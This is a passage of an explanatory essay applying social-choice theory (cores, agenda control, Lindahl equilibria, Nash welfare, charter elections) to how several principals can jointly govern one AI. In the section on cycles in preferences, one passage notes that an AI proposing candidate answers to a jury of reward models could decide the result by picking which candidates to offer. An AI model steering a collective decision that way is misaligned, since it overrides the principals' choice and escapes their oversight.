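The average of the three ideal points, (2, 2), loses to (3, 3) because B and C are closer to (3, 3). But (3, 3) loses to (3, 0), which A and B prefer, and (3, 0) loses to (2, 2), which A and C prefer.

No other policy is stable either. A pair can find a policy that both members prefer unless the current one lies on the straight line between their ideal points. The three lines form a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides.

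We can use the same geometry to find when a core must exist. If principals care only about how far a policy is from their ideal points, a coalition cannot improve on a policy within the region spanned by its members' ideal points. For three members, this region is a triangle. The core is the overlap of these regions for all the winning coalitions. By Helly's theorem, a finite collection of such regions in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of them do. A core must therefore exist if every d + 1 winning coalitions share a member, because that member's ideal point lies in all their regions.

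Any d + 1 winning coalitions share a member if d + 1 is less than the Nakamura number. So a core is guaranteed if the number of dimensions, d, is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. Other proofs extend this result to all preferences that are continuous and convex (a mixture of two policies is never worse than the worse of the two), as long as the available policies form a closed, bounded and convex set. For three principals who decide by majority, a core is guaranteed in one dimension but not in two. For nine principals who require seven votes, it is guaranteed in up to three dimensions.

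For a committee that counts votes, we can turn this into a threshold. Each winning coalition leaves out at most n − q principals, so d + 1 of them leave out at most (d + 1)(n − q). They must share a member if this is less than n, which means that

q/n > d/(d + 1).

Joseph Greenberg published this condition in 1979. It requires the following majorities:

| Dimensions | Share of votes needed | Votes needed out of nine |
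|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | More than 2/3 | 7 |
| 3 | More than 3/4 | 7 |
| 4 | More than 4/5 | 8 |
| 7 | More than 7/8 | 8 |
| 8 | More than 8/9 | 9 |

### How many dimensions an AI's objectives have

A dimension is any aspect of the AI's behavior that the committee can vary independently and that principals disagree about. Autonomy and publication are two examples, and others might include how the AI weighs privacy against usefulness, whose instructions come first when they conflict, and how much computing power goes to each principal's projects. A long document of rules for an AI could have dozens of dimensions.

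*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses six dimensions from a questionnaire on moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. If a committee of 30 could set an AI's position on each dimension separately, it would need a threshold of more than 6/7 of the votes, or 26 out of 30, to guarantee a core. With one dimension, a threshold of 16 would be enough.

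Stability under majority rule depends on how many independent ways members' preferences differ, which may be fewer than the number of topics. If everyone who wants more autonomy also wants more publication, and in the same proportion, all the ideal points lie on one line. The median point on that line is stable under majority rule, however many topics the policy covers. Freedman draws on research suggesting that a few shared factors can capture most differences between people's preferences over AI outputs. But with even two factors, simple majority rule does not guarantee a core.

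### Control of the agenda

Without a core, the outcome can depend on who makes the proposals. Suppose the current policy is (2, 2) and C alone decides what the committee votes on:

| Vote | Winning proposal | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | B and C |
| 2 | (3, 0) | A and B |
| 3 | (5.5, 2.8) | B and C |
| 4 | (0, 6) | A and C |

C gets its ideal policy in four votes, although A and B would both rather have kept (2, 2). In the second vote, C proposes a policy that it likes less than the current one, because that policy makes the next step possible. In the third, the committee adopts a policy that all three members like less than (4, 1.5). Each vote is reasonable for the majority if its members compare only the two policies being voted on.

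Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that examples like this are typical. Majority rule has a core in two or more dimensions only if the voters' ideal points are almost perfectly symmetric. With an odd number of voters, for example, one ideal point might be in the middle, with the others paired on exactly opposite sides of it. If this symmetry fails "in even the slightest degree" (*On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*), a cycle runs through the whole space. Someone who controls the agenda can lead the committee from any policy to any other, as long as the members do not look ahead.

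A committee can reduce this power by voting on one dimension at a time. In the example, A and C would set autonomy to 0, and A and B would set publication to 0. The result is A's ideal point, (0, 0), and no majority wants to change just one of the numbers. B and C would both gain from moving to (3, 3), so the outcome is stable only while the rules forbid combined proposals. The political scientist William Riker objected to such solutions in general, arguing that people who lose under a procedure will eventually try to change it.

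### The 64 percent rule

Greenberg's threshold works for every possible pattern of preferences, however unlikely. In 1988, Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that about 64 percent of the votes is enough in any number of dimensions if, roughly, voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, and there are many voters whose ideal points have a concave density. A concave density cannot have several separate peaks, so the voters cannot be split into distant camps.

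Suppose many thousands of users vote, and their ideal points are spread evenly over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). The average is again (2, 2). A rival policy wins the users on its side of a straight line, and (2, 2) always lies on the other side. The rival does best if the line runs parallel to a side of the triangle and passes just beside (2, 2). The policy at (2, 2) then keeps a smaller triangle with just over 4/9 of the users, and the rival wins just under 5/9, or about 55.6 percent. A threshold of 56 percent therefore makes (2, 2) stable.

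With an even spread over a convex region in d dimensions, the largest share that can vote against the average is

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

This is 1/2 in one dimension and 5/9 in two. It rises with each added dimension but never reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent. The same upper bound applies to uneven populations with a concave density.

The 64 percent rule offers little to a committee of three companies or nine governments, because so few voters can't form a smooth population. If the users in the example were split equally among the corners, two thirds of them would vote to replace (2, 2). The rule is therefore more promising for a vote among an AI's users than among its owners, but only if the users are not deeply polarized.

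### Deadlock

A high threshold makes policies stable because it makes them hard to change. If changing a policy takes eight of nine votes, any two principals can keep the current policy even if the other seven want to replace it. Under a unanimity rule, every point in the triangle of A, B and C is in the core. If the AI starts at (6, 0), B's ideal, it stays there as long as B wants it to. Whoever chooses the first policy may therefore have more influence than anyone who votes later.

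This is a particular problem for an AI that stays in use for many years. Freedman warns that an AI aligned to a fixed set of values may hold back moral change, and imagines a system that still followed its designers' values from 1956. A committee with a high voting threshold could cause the same problem even if most of its members had changed their minds.

Hersch and Houser's *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott* explains that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), argued that unanimity protects individuals best but makes decisions very hard to reach. They therefore recommended it only for choosing the constitution, which can then allow less demanding rules for ordinary decisions. The owners of an AI could likewise agree unanimously on a few limits and a voting rule, then adjust the AI's policy within those limits by a smaller majority.

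They could also divide the voters into two chambers, such as a board of the AI's owners and a panel of its users, and require a majority in each. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* (Bottom, Eavey and colleagues, 2000) finds that this makes a core more likely, including in some situations where a single chamber would have none. It does not guarantee a core. With three members in each chamber, the Nakamura number is still 3, because there are three winning coalitions such that no member belongs to all three.

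### Committees in the laboratory

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports the best-known experiments on how real committees behave with and without a core. Fiorina and Plott asked groups of five people to choose a point in a two-dimensional space, and paid each person more the closer the group's choice was to that person's ideal point. Nobody learned how much the others could earn. Each group started from an unattractive point at the edge, voted on amendments, and finished when a majority voted to adjourn.

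In the first series, which had 40 experiments, the core was one member's ideal point. In another series, Fiorina and Plott moved that point slightly so that no core existed. Hersch and Houser report that Fiorina and Plott expected the formal models to do badly. But the core predicted the outcomes best of all the theories compared. When there was no core, the outcomes were only slightly more spread out and still clustered near the center.

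Two details limit what we can infer from this. First, the results differed considerably between high and low stakes, and the core predicted well when members cared strongly about the outcome. Second, 17 of the 40 outcomes in the first series would have been different if the experimenters had stopped as soon as a proposal had beaten five others. In *Experiments in Political Economy*, Palfrey (2014) similarly concludes that, across the early committee experiments, how well the theories worked depended on the participants' preferences and on the detailed rules for making proposals and voting.

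Later experiments gave the core less support. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reported that a committee's choice did not depend only on whether a core existed. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two sets of ideal points from Fiorina and Plott but had each committee decide many times. Outcomes moved away from the core over time, and the absence of a core again made no noticeable difference.

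In a follow-up in Cologne, 48 committees of five each made 20 decisions in a space of 200 by 150 units. The experiment varied both the existence of a core and the distance between the members' ideal points:

| Ideal points | Core exists | Average change from one decision to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | Yes | 6.0 units |
| Close together | No | 9.4 units |
| Far apart | Yes | 24.9 units |
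| Far apart | No | 27.5 units |

The distance between ideal points mattered much more than whether there was a core. Committees that had a core chose it in only 35 of 240 decisions when their members' ideal points were close together, and in 55 of 240 when they were far apart. Fairness is a likely explanation. In a quarter of all decisions, the proposer offered a policy that would lower their own payoff, and the outcomes leaned toward the member who did worst under the core.

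Another explanation is that voters look ahead. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In the agenda example, (4, 1.5) covers (5.5, 2.8) because all three principals prefer it. A voter who looks ahead has little reason to support a covered policy. A reanalysis of many earlier experiments found that over 90 percent of the chosen points were uncovered. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, calls the uncovered set the leading preference-based explanation for why majority decisions are predictable in practice, but argues that it is incomplete because it assumes purely selfish voters.

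A committee in charge of an AI may therefore avoid wild swings even if the core is empty. But the participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, and nobody could use an early victory to take over the voting procedure.

### Cycles in preferences over an AI's answers

AI developers already combine many people's preferences when they train a model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual model, which Freedman describes, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j depends on their scores rᵢ and rⱼ:

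P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

A single list of scores cannot represent a cycle. Suppose equal numbers of people have the rankings of A, B and C at the start of this section. Two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. To match these preferences, x would have to score higher than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x. The model's best fit gives all three the same score, which looks like indifference, although two thirds of the people would prefer a different answer whichever one the AI chose.

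Freedman proposes keeping people's preferences separate. Each juror is a small reward model fitted to one person's choices. The AI writes several candidate answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To demonstrate the method, she simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with values that she specified by hand, and compared four voting rules. When all 30 jurors came from one century, the rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one question out of three:

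| Question | Most first places (plurality) | Points for each rank (Borda) | Repeated elimination (instant runoff) | Most head-to-head wins (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Answer 6 | Answer 8 | Answer 6 | Answer 8 |
| Marriage | Answer 4 | Answer 6 | Answer 4 | Answer 6 |
| Witchcraft | Answer 3 | Answer 3 | Answer 3 | Answer 3 |

(The table gives the most frequent winner over 200 random juries.)

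Disagreement between the rules does not prove that there was a cycle. If one answer beats every other head to head, the Copeland rule always picks it, while plurality may pick an answer that a majority would replace. But the Copeland rule also produces a winner, or a tie, when no answer is in the core, so we cannot tell from its result alone whether a majority would prefer something else. With 30 jurors and simple majority rule, the Nakamura number is 3, so the core is guaranteed to contain an answer only if there are at most two candidates. The same guarantee for nine candidates would require a threshold of 27 votes.

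Such juries may also lack the concern for fellow members that steadied the human committees. A juror in this system may value equality in the answers it ranks, but it does not accept a worse answer for the sake of another juror who keeps losing.

Freedman suggests that the jury limits an AI's control over the outcome, because the AI can only propose candidates. This holds if the jurors agree on what is best, but if their preferences form a cycle, the AI can decide the result by choosing which candidates to propose. With the committee of A, B and C, it gets x by proposing only x and y, y by proposing only y and z, and z by proposing only z and x.

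## Dividing one AI's effort among several goals

Under majority rule, the winning coalition controls the whole AI. The principals could instead divide the AI's effort, so that a third of the principals directs a third of that effort. Effort might mean computing time, working hours or, if the principals use a lottery, the probability that the AI pursues a given goal.

Suppose A, B and C share an AI with one unit of effort. Each has a favorite goal that the other two don't care about, and all three see some value in a compromise goal. The table gives the invented payoffs from spending the whole unit on one goal:

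| Goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B's favorite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C's favorite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each principal puts its third of the effort into its own favorite goal, everyone gets 1/3, but if they put all the effort into the compromise, everyone gets 0.5. The compromise is a public good, so each principal also benefits from the effort that the other two put into it.

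### The proportional core

An allocation x lists the effort xⱼ that each goal j receives. The proportional core is the core when a coalition of s of the n principals may leave with s/n of the effort, as in one version of the hospital example. A coalition that leaves is assumed to expect nothing useful from the remaining effort.

In the example, no coalition blocks spending everything on the compromise:

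- One principal directs 1/3 of the effort, so it can get at most 1/3 alone.
- A pair directs 2/3. A unit of effort adds at most 1 to the pair's combined payoff, whether it goes to a favorite or to the compromise, so the pair can get at most 2/3 in total. Both members can gain only if their total is more than 1.
- All three together get 1.5 in total from the compromise, and no other allocation gives them more.

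But the compromise has to be worth at least 1/3 to each principal. If it were worth only 0.3, any of them could get 1/3 by spending its third of the effort on its own favorite goal.

### Personal prices

Thirty principals can form more than a billion coalitions, so checking each one is impractical, but a Lindahl equilibrium makes this unnecessary. According to Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Duncan Foley defined the equilibrium in 1970 and named it after Erik Lindahl, who in 1919 had proposed taxes that differ from person to person.

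Each principal i has a budget Bᵢ, which is its share of the effort, and faces a personal price pᵢⱼ for each unit of effort on goal j. An allocation and a set of prices form a Lindahl equilibrium if:

- Every principal can afford the allocation at its own prices.
- No principal can afford another allocation that it prefers.
- For each goal, the principals' prices add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the goal receives any effort.

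No money changes hands, and a principal's price for a goal is the fraction of that goal's effort that comes out of the principal's budget. Principals face different prices but all choose the same allocation, unlike buyers in an ordinary market, who face the same prices and buy different things.

These prices support the compromise in the example:

| Goal | A's price | B's price | C's price | Sum |
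|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B's favorite | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C's favorite | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Compromise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

With a budget of 1/3, A can afford either one unit of the compromise or half a unit of its favorite, and each option gives it 0.5. A therefore can't do better than the compromise, and neither can B or C. The favorites receive no effort because the prices for each one add up to only 2/3 of its cost.

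Kroer and Peters give a formula for these prices when payoffs are proportional to effort. If goal j is worth vᵢⱼ per unit to principal i, and i's total payoff is uᵢ(x), then

pᵢⱼ = Bᵢ vᵢⱼ / uᵢ(x)

for every goal that receives effort. (For the other goals, this is the lowest price that works.) A's price for the compromise is (1/3 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1/3, and its price for its favorite is (1/3 × 1)/0.5 = 2/3.

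### Why no coalition blocks a Lindahl equilibrium

Foley proved that every Lindahl equilibrium is in the core. Suppose a coalition S could block the equilibrium with an allocation z that uses only its members' share of the effort.

1. Every member prefers z, so no member can afford z at its own prices. Otherwise, it would have chosen z.
2. The cost of z to all the members together is therefore more than their combined budgets.
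3. For each goal, all the principals' prices add up to at most 1, so the members' prices do too. The cost of z to the members is therefore at most the amount of effort it uses, which is at most their combined budgets.

The last two steps contradict each other, so S cannot block.

Step 3 assumes that no price is negative. If C disliked a goal, C might need a negative price, as compensation, to accept effort on it. The other principals' prices could then add up to more than 1, and the argument would fail. The result itself can also fail, as in the earlier example with three equal budgets, where player 3 disliked a good that players 1 and 2 wanted and the core was empty.

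The effort also has to be divisible. Song and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* that when it is not, neither a Lindahl equilibrium nor the proportional core is guaranteed to exist. The next section covers indivisible choices.

### Maximizing the product of utilities

A Lindahl equilibrium is simple to find when payoffs are proportional to effort and each goal can absorb any amount of it. With equal budgets, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximize Nash welfare, the product of the principals' utilities. We can also show directly that these allocations are in the proportional core.

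Let x maximize Nash welfare, let y be any other allocation, and let rᵢ = uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) be the ratio of principal i's new utility to its old one. The first step is to prove the ratio bound:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ n.

Suppose the principals move a small fraction ε of the way from x to y. If utilities are concave, principal i gets at least (1 − ε)uᵢ(x) + εuᵢ(y), which is 1 + ε(rᵢ − 1) times its old utility. The product of these factors is at most 1, because x maximizes the product of utilities. For very small ε, the product is approximately 1 + ε Σ(rᵢ − 1), so Σ(rᵢ − 1) is at most 0, which gives the bound.

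Suppose a coalition of s principals blocks x with an allocation z that uses s/n of the effort. Multiplying every amount in z by n/s gives an allocation y that uses all the effort. If utilities are linear, each member's utility under y is n/s times its utility under z, and therefore more than n/s times its utility under x. The ratios of the s members alone then add up to more than n, which contradicts the bound.

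In the first section, the hospital and the university could reject the policy with the largest Nash product because they could build a good AI of their own. Here a coalition can direct only its share of the joint effort, so it has no such advantage.

The two steps of the proof make different assumptions. The ratio bound holds for all concave utilities, but the second step needs linear ones. If each unit of effort is worth less than the last, a coalition with half the effort may get more than half of what it could get from all of it. For concave utilities in general, the bound guarantees only the scaled-utility core. There, a breakaway coalition chooses how to use all the effort, but we multiply its members' utilities by s/n. Kroer and Peters describe this as a much weaker requirement. (A later section applies it to jointly trained models.)

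Lotteries avoid this difficulty. If the shares are the probabilities that the AI will pursue each goal, expected utility is linear in those shares by definition.

### Goals that can use only so much effort

Some goals can use only a limited amount of effort. Once an AI has checked all of a hospital's old records, for example, it has nothing left to do for that goal. Kroer and Peters show that maximizing Nash welfare can produce an unstable allocation when goals are limited in this way.

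In one example, three principals, A, B and C, have 2 units of effort each. A and B share a goal that can use at most 3 units, and each principal also has a goal of its own that can use any amount. A unit of effort spent on a goal is worth 1 to each principal who cares about that goal.

| Allocation | Shared goal of A and B | A's own goal | B's own goal | C's own goal | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
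| Maximum Nash welfare | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| A and B leave | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 3.5, 3.5, – |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |

A and B block the first allocation because they can do better with their own 4 units. That allocation gives C an extra unit of effort because A and B already do well from their shared goal, which in effect penalizes them for having a goal in common. The Lindahl equilibrium gives A and B the full benefit of their agreement and leaves C with the 2 units it started with.

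The proof fails in this case because we cannot scale up A and B's plan. Using all 6 units in the same proportions would put 4.5 units into a goal that can use only 3. But the Nash rule still comes within a factor of 2 of the core, according to Kroer and Peters.

Limits also allow more than one equilibrium. A and B could each contribute 1.5 units to their shared goal, as in the table, or A could contribute 2 and B only 1. B would then have a unit left for its own goal, and the payoffs would be 3 for A and 4 for B. Both outcomes are Lindahl equilibria, so the principals still have to agree on how much each contributes to the shared goal.

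### Finding the equilibrium

When goals have no limits, the principals can reach the equilibrium by repeating a simple step. In each round, every principal divides its budget among the goals in proportion to the payoff it got from each one in the previous round.

Suppose that, in the first example with three principals, the AI starts with a quarter of its effort on each of the four goals. A gets 1/4 from its favorite and 1/8 from the compromise, so in the next round it gives a third of its budget to the compromise. B and C do the same, which raises the compromise's share of the effort from 25% to 33%. The share rises to 43% and then 53% in the following two rounds, and it is about 95% after ten rounds.

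Thomas Cover discovered this procedure in 1984 for choosing investments, but for almost forty years nobody could say how fast it was certain to converge. Kroer and Peters prove that, with one unit of effort and m goals, the logarithm of Nash welfare is within log(m)/t of its maximum after t rounds. (Renbo Zhao proved the same rate independently in 2023.)

It was harder to find an equilibrium when goals have limits. Researchers had asked in 2016 whether an efficient method existed, and Kroer and Peters give the first one. Let bᵢⱼ be the effort that principal i contributes to goal j, so that xⱼ is the sum of these contributions. Their method maximizes

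Σ bᵢⱼ (log vᵢⱼ − log(bᵢⱼ/xⱼ)),

subject to every principal's budget and every goal's limit. (They first rescale the values so that all positive ones are above 1.) The first term favors contributions to goals that the contributor values highly. The second favors goals whose supporters share the cost evenly. In the example with limits, this method selects the equilibrium in which A and B contribute 1.5 each.

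The solution is usually approximate, because even small examples can have equilibria that can't be written exactly as fractions. But the method can reach any level of accuracy in a reasonable time. Kroer and Peters tested it on data from cities that let residents vote on public spending. The slowest case, from Warsaw, had 14,897 voters and 134 projects and took 822 seconds to solve, so a consortium with a few dozen members should have no trouble computing a solution.

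The same method can handle diminishing returns. We split each goal into stages, such as the first 10 hours of work, the next 10 hours and so on, and treat each stage as a separate goal with a limit. If payoffs are proportional to effort within each stage, and each principal has enough useful work for the AI to do, the result is in the proportional core.

### When the AI has to cause harm

A shared AI may also have to impose a burden on someone. Suppose it must go offline for maintenance during the day or at night. A and B need it during the day, and C needs it at night. Each principal's burden is the share of the downtime that falls in the hours when it needs the AI.

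Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, show that the usual core makes no sense for such choices. A coalition that directed only a third of the downtime would have less downtime than before, so it would always want to leave. With household chores, we could solve this by making a coalition that leaves do all the chores itself. But A and B can't bear the downtime at night for C, because only C needs the AI then.

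The ratio bound has a counterpart for harms. An allocation x of harms is proportionally fair if, for every alternative y, the ratios of harm under y to harm under x add up to at least n. For beneficial goals, proportional fairness, Lindahl equilibrium and maximum Nash welfare all select the same allocations. Cookson and colleagues prove that proportional fairness and Lindahl equilibrium still coincide for harms, but the allocations they select can be unfair.

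In the maintenance example, only one proportionally fair allocation gives every principal some of the burden. It puts two thirds of the downtime during the day, when it affects two principals, and one third at night, when it affects one. If nine principals needed the AI during the day and one needed it at night, 90% of the downtime would fall during the day. Of all the ways to split the downtime between day and night, this allocation maximizes the product of the principals' costs, so a group suffers more as it grows.

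Proportional fairness can also treat an individual principal badly. In another example, the first option gives principal 1 a loss of 1 and principal 2 a loss of 0, while the second gives principal 1 a loss of 0.5 and principal 2 a loss of 1. The only proportionally fair allocation that gives both a positive loss is to choose the second option every time, which is the worst possible outcome for principal 2. If each principal chose half the time, principal 2's loss would be at most 0.5.

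Cookson and colleagues fix this by turning harms into benefits. They measure how much better each option is for a principal than that principal's worst option, then maximize the product of these gains. This method schedules one third of the downtime during the day and two thirds at night, as if each principal had directed a third of the downtime away from its own hours. In the other example, the method chooses each option half the time.

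This rule satisfies a new version of the core, called the completion core. A coalition of s of the n principals may direct s/n of the choice, and each member assumes that the rest will go to whatever is worst for it. This assumption resembles the alpha rule from the section on retaliation. The completion core guarantees each principal at least what it would get from choosing its best option with probability 1/n and otherwise receiving its worst.

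The new rule is not always better. Suppose that for every principal there is an option that burdens only that principal, such as having it do all the supervision of the AI. A proportionally fair allocation in which everyone has a positive burden then limits each principal to 1/n of its highest possible burden. The new rule does not guarantee this limit. Before deciding how to divide a burden, the principals therefore need to know whether they can assign it to just one of them.

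### Principals who misstate their wishes

Lindahl prices depend on how much each principal values each goal, and a principal may have reason to lie about its values. In the first example, suppose A claims that the compromise is worth only 0.1 to it instead of 0.5. The AI then maximizes Nash welfare using the reported values, spending about 26% of its effort on A's favorite and 74% on the compromise. A's true payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, while B's and C's fall to about 0.37. A gains because the AI now works on its favorite, and A still benefits from the compromise, which mostly uses B's and C's shares of the effort.

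If B then tells the same lie, the AI puts no effort into the compromise and everyone gets 1/3. A's lie works only if the others report honestly, and A may not know whether they will.

Kroer and Peters cite proofs that every efficient rule that always selects an outcome in the core can reward misreporting, even if principals only say which goals they approve of. When principals can give each goal any value, the only rules that never reward misreporting are close to dictatorships.

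An honest principal still has some protection, because a Lindahl equilibrium gives it at least what it could get by putting its own share toward its favorite goal, whatever the others report. B and C still got more than 1/3 after A's lie. Multiplying all of a principal's reported values by the same number doesn't change the result under the Nash rule, so a lie can only help if it misstates how much the principal values one goal relative to another. The other principals may notice such a lie if A keeps using the results of a compromise that it claimed not to value.

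### Who gets how much effort

Principals can have different budgets, although most of the examples so far use equal ones. Kroer and Peters allow any budgets, and a Lindahl equilibrium exists for all of them. The Nash rule then raises each principal's utility to the power of that principal's budget before multiplying the results together.

Suppose A controls 60% of the effort, and B and C control 20% each. A would now block putting all the effort into the compromise, which gives it 0.5, because it could get 0.6 alone. With equal budgets, A could not credibly have objected. The equilibrium now puts 20% of the effort into A's favorite and 80% into the compromise, which gives A 0.6 and the others 0.4 each. We can use the core to identify stable agreements only after we have decided what each principal is entitled to.

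Choosing equal budgets is therefore a moral decision. Equal budgets give a company with ten employees as much influence as a government that represents millions of people. They also reward a principal that can register as two. Budgets could instead reflect population, contributions to building the AI, or how much the AI's behavior affects each party, and each would favor different principals.

Equal budgets also don't reflect need. The Nash rule doesn't depend on the overall scale of a principal's values, so a hospital with lives at stake gets no more effort than a firm that wants better advertising. The rule could account for need only if the principals agreed on how to compare it, and each would then have a reason to exaggerate its own.

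One reply is that other procedures also depend on such a choice, including a committee with one vote per member. With budgets, the choice is explicit, and the principals can discuss and change the numbers without changing the method. Equal shares are a reasonable default when nobody can justify a larger claim. But a principal that contributed most of the computing power would probably reject them if it could take that power elsewhere.

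## Choosing a fixed number of rules for an AI

Instead of dividing their AI's effort, the principals could write a charter with a limited number of rules. They must adopt each rule whole or leave it out, so the arguments about divisible effort no longer apply directly. Researchers usually study this problem as the election of a committee, with the principals as voters and the rules as candidates.

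Suppose six principals can put up to three rules in an AI's charter. Four of them approve a, b and c, and the other two approve only d. Each wants the charter to contain as many of its approved rules as possible. With three rules for six principals, any two of them can claim one rule.

If the charter contains a, b and c, the two who approve d get nothing. They block it because they can replace the whole list with d alone. If the charter contains a, b and d, nobody blocks it. The four who approve a, b and c can claim two rules and already have two they approve, while the others already have the only rule they want. The core also contains the lists {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}.

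In general, n principals choose a list W of k rules. A group S can claim a list T of its own if

|S| ≥ |T| × n/k,

and it blocks W if every member approves more rules in T than in W.

### With approvals, a stable list always exists

For almost ten years, nobody knew whether the core could be empty under this definition. In September, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that it is never empty, for any number of principals and any length of list.

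Their proof gives each principal an imaginary budget of 1. A principal spends part of it on adopted rules that it approves and keeps the rest in reserve. A list is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

- No principal pays more for any single rule than it keeps in reserve.
- No adopted rule receives more than n/k in total.
- For each rule left out, the principals who approve it have less than n/k in reserve between them.

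In the example, n/k is 2. For the list with a, b and d, each of the four supporters of a, b and c can pay 1/3 for a and 1/3 for b and keep 1/3. The other two can each pay 1/2 for d and keep 1/2. No rule receives more than 4/3, and the supporters of c have only 4/3 in reserve. For the list with a, b and c, the two supporters of d have nothing to pay for, so they keep 2 in reserve, which violates the third condition.

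These payments rule out blocking. Suppose a group S prefers a list T. Let each member keep paying for its approved rules that are on both lists, and pay its reserve for each new rule it approves. Every member gains more approved rules than it loses, and its reserve is at least as large as any payment it stops making, so each member pays at least 1 in total and the group pays at least |S|. But no rule in T receives more than n/k, and the new ones receive less, so the total is below |T| × n/k and the group is too small to claim T.

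The hard part was proving that some list always has such payments. An obvious candidate for finding one is proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each principal gives a list 1 point for the first rule on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the list with the most points wins. In the example, the list of a, b and d wins with 8 points, while a, b and c gets about 7.3.

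This method can still choose an unstable list. In an example from Becker and colleagues, four voters fill eight places, so each can claim two. A and B both approve rules 1 and 2, and each also approves one rule of its own. C and D both approve the same six other rules. A list of rules 1 and 2 and the six others ties for the most points, but it gives A and B only two approved rules each. Together, A and B can claim four places and fill them with rules 1 and 2 and their two individual rules, which would give each of them three approved rules. The Nash rule had the same fault when goals could use only a limited amount of effort, because it too penalized A and B for having something in common.

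Becker and colleagues score each list by how evenly the principals can spread their budgets without spending more than n/k on any rule, a measure they call harmonic entropy. If the supporters of a rule that is not on the list have at least n/k in reserve, adding that rule raises the score by at least n/k. The principals can then remove some other rule, which lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). The swap increases the score, so the list with the highest score cannot leave out such a rule.

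This also gives a fast way to find a stable list. The principals start with any list and keep making swaps that raise the score by more than a small amount. For a charter of twenty rules, they need at most about 3,000 swaps, however many principals there are. However, another stable list might help some principals and hurt none. The list with the highest score does not have this problem, but finding it can take impractically long.

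Becker and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and that they then checked and rewrote the proof. A version of the theorem has passed a check in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

### The Nash core

The earlier existence results that Becker and colleagues list covered only special cases. Some applied to elections of any size but required a particular structure, such as voters choosing between parties that could each fill every seat. Others limited the number of seats, candidates or voters. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), by the same three researchers, proved existence when voters submit at most seven different sets of approvals. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) then proved it for up to eight individual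 voters.

Goel and colleagues first allow fractions of a rule and correct the Nash rule by giving popular rules less weight. In the previous section's example, A and B shared a goal that could use only 3 units of effort. If that goal counts half as much in their utilities, the stable allocation gives A, B and C a weighted utility of 2 each, and it now maximizes the product. A rule's weight can be below 1 only if the list includes that rule in full. Goel and colleagues call an allocation with suitable weights a Nash core solution and prove that it is always in the core for fractional lists.

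The next step is to replace the fractions with whole rules. Suppose a stable fractional list gives a principal 2.6 approved rules. A list of whole rules is also stable if it gives this principal at least 2 approved rules and gives everyone else at least their fractional utility rounded down. To block the new list, a group containing this principal would have to give them at least 3 approved rules, which is more than 2.6. The group would also have to give every other member more than their fractional utility, so it could have blocked the fractional list too.

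Such a list always exists with five or fewer principals, but may not with more. Goel and colleagues needed a computer-assisted proof to cover the remaining cases with eight principals. They also define a Nash core for whole rules, which combines the weights with Thiele's points, and conjecture that a slightly weaker version of it always exists. There is now another proof that the core is nonempty, but the weights are still useful as evidence that a particular list is stable, because principals can check them quickly, while checking every group that might block a list can be impractical.

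### When principals rank the rules

Approvals count all of a principal's approved rules as equally good. If some matter more than others, the core can be empty. Suppose A, B and C rank rules x, y and z in the voting cycle from the section on committees, and D, E and F rank three other rules in the same way. Each principal cares only about the rules in its own cycle, and the charter again has room for three rules.

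One of these two groups of principals gets at most one of its own rules. If A, B and C get only x, then B and C both prefer z, and two principals are enough to claim one rule. If they get only y or only z, two of them again prefer another rule. The same is true of the other group, so every list is unstable.

Song and Nguyen let a group block only if it is larger than its share, which would prevent B and C from blocking here. But the core can be empty under their definition too. Researchers have therefore looked for approximate versions that always exist. These make it harder to block, either by requiring larger gains or by requiring larger groups:

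| What principals report | When a group can block | Does a stable list always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | It has its share, and every member gets more approved rules | Yes |
| A value from 0 to 1 for each rule | It has its share, and every member gains at least 1 | Yes |
| Any ranking of lists | It has more than 6.24 times its share, and every member prefers the new list | Yes |
| Any ranking of lists | The same, with a factor below 2 | Not always |

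(The last two rows assume that adding a rule never makes a list worse for anyone.)

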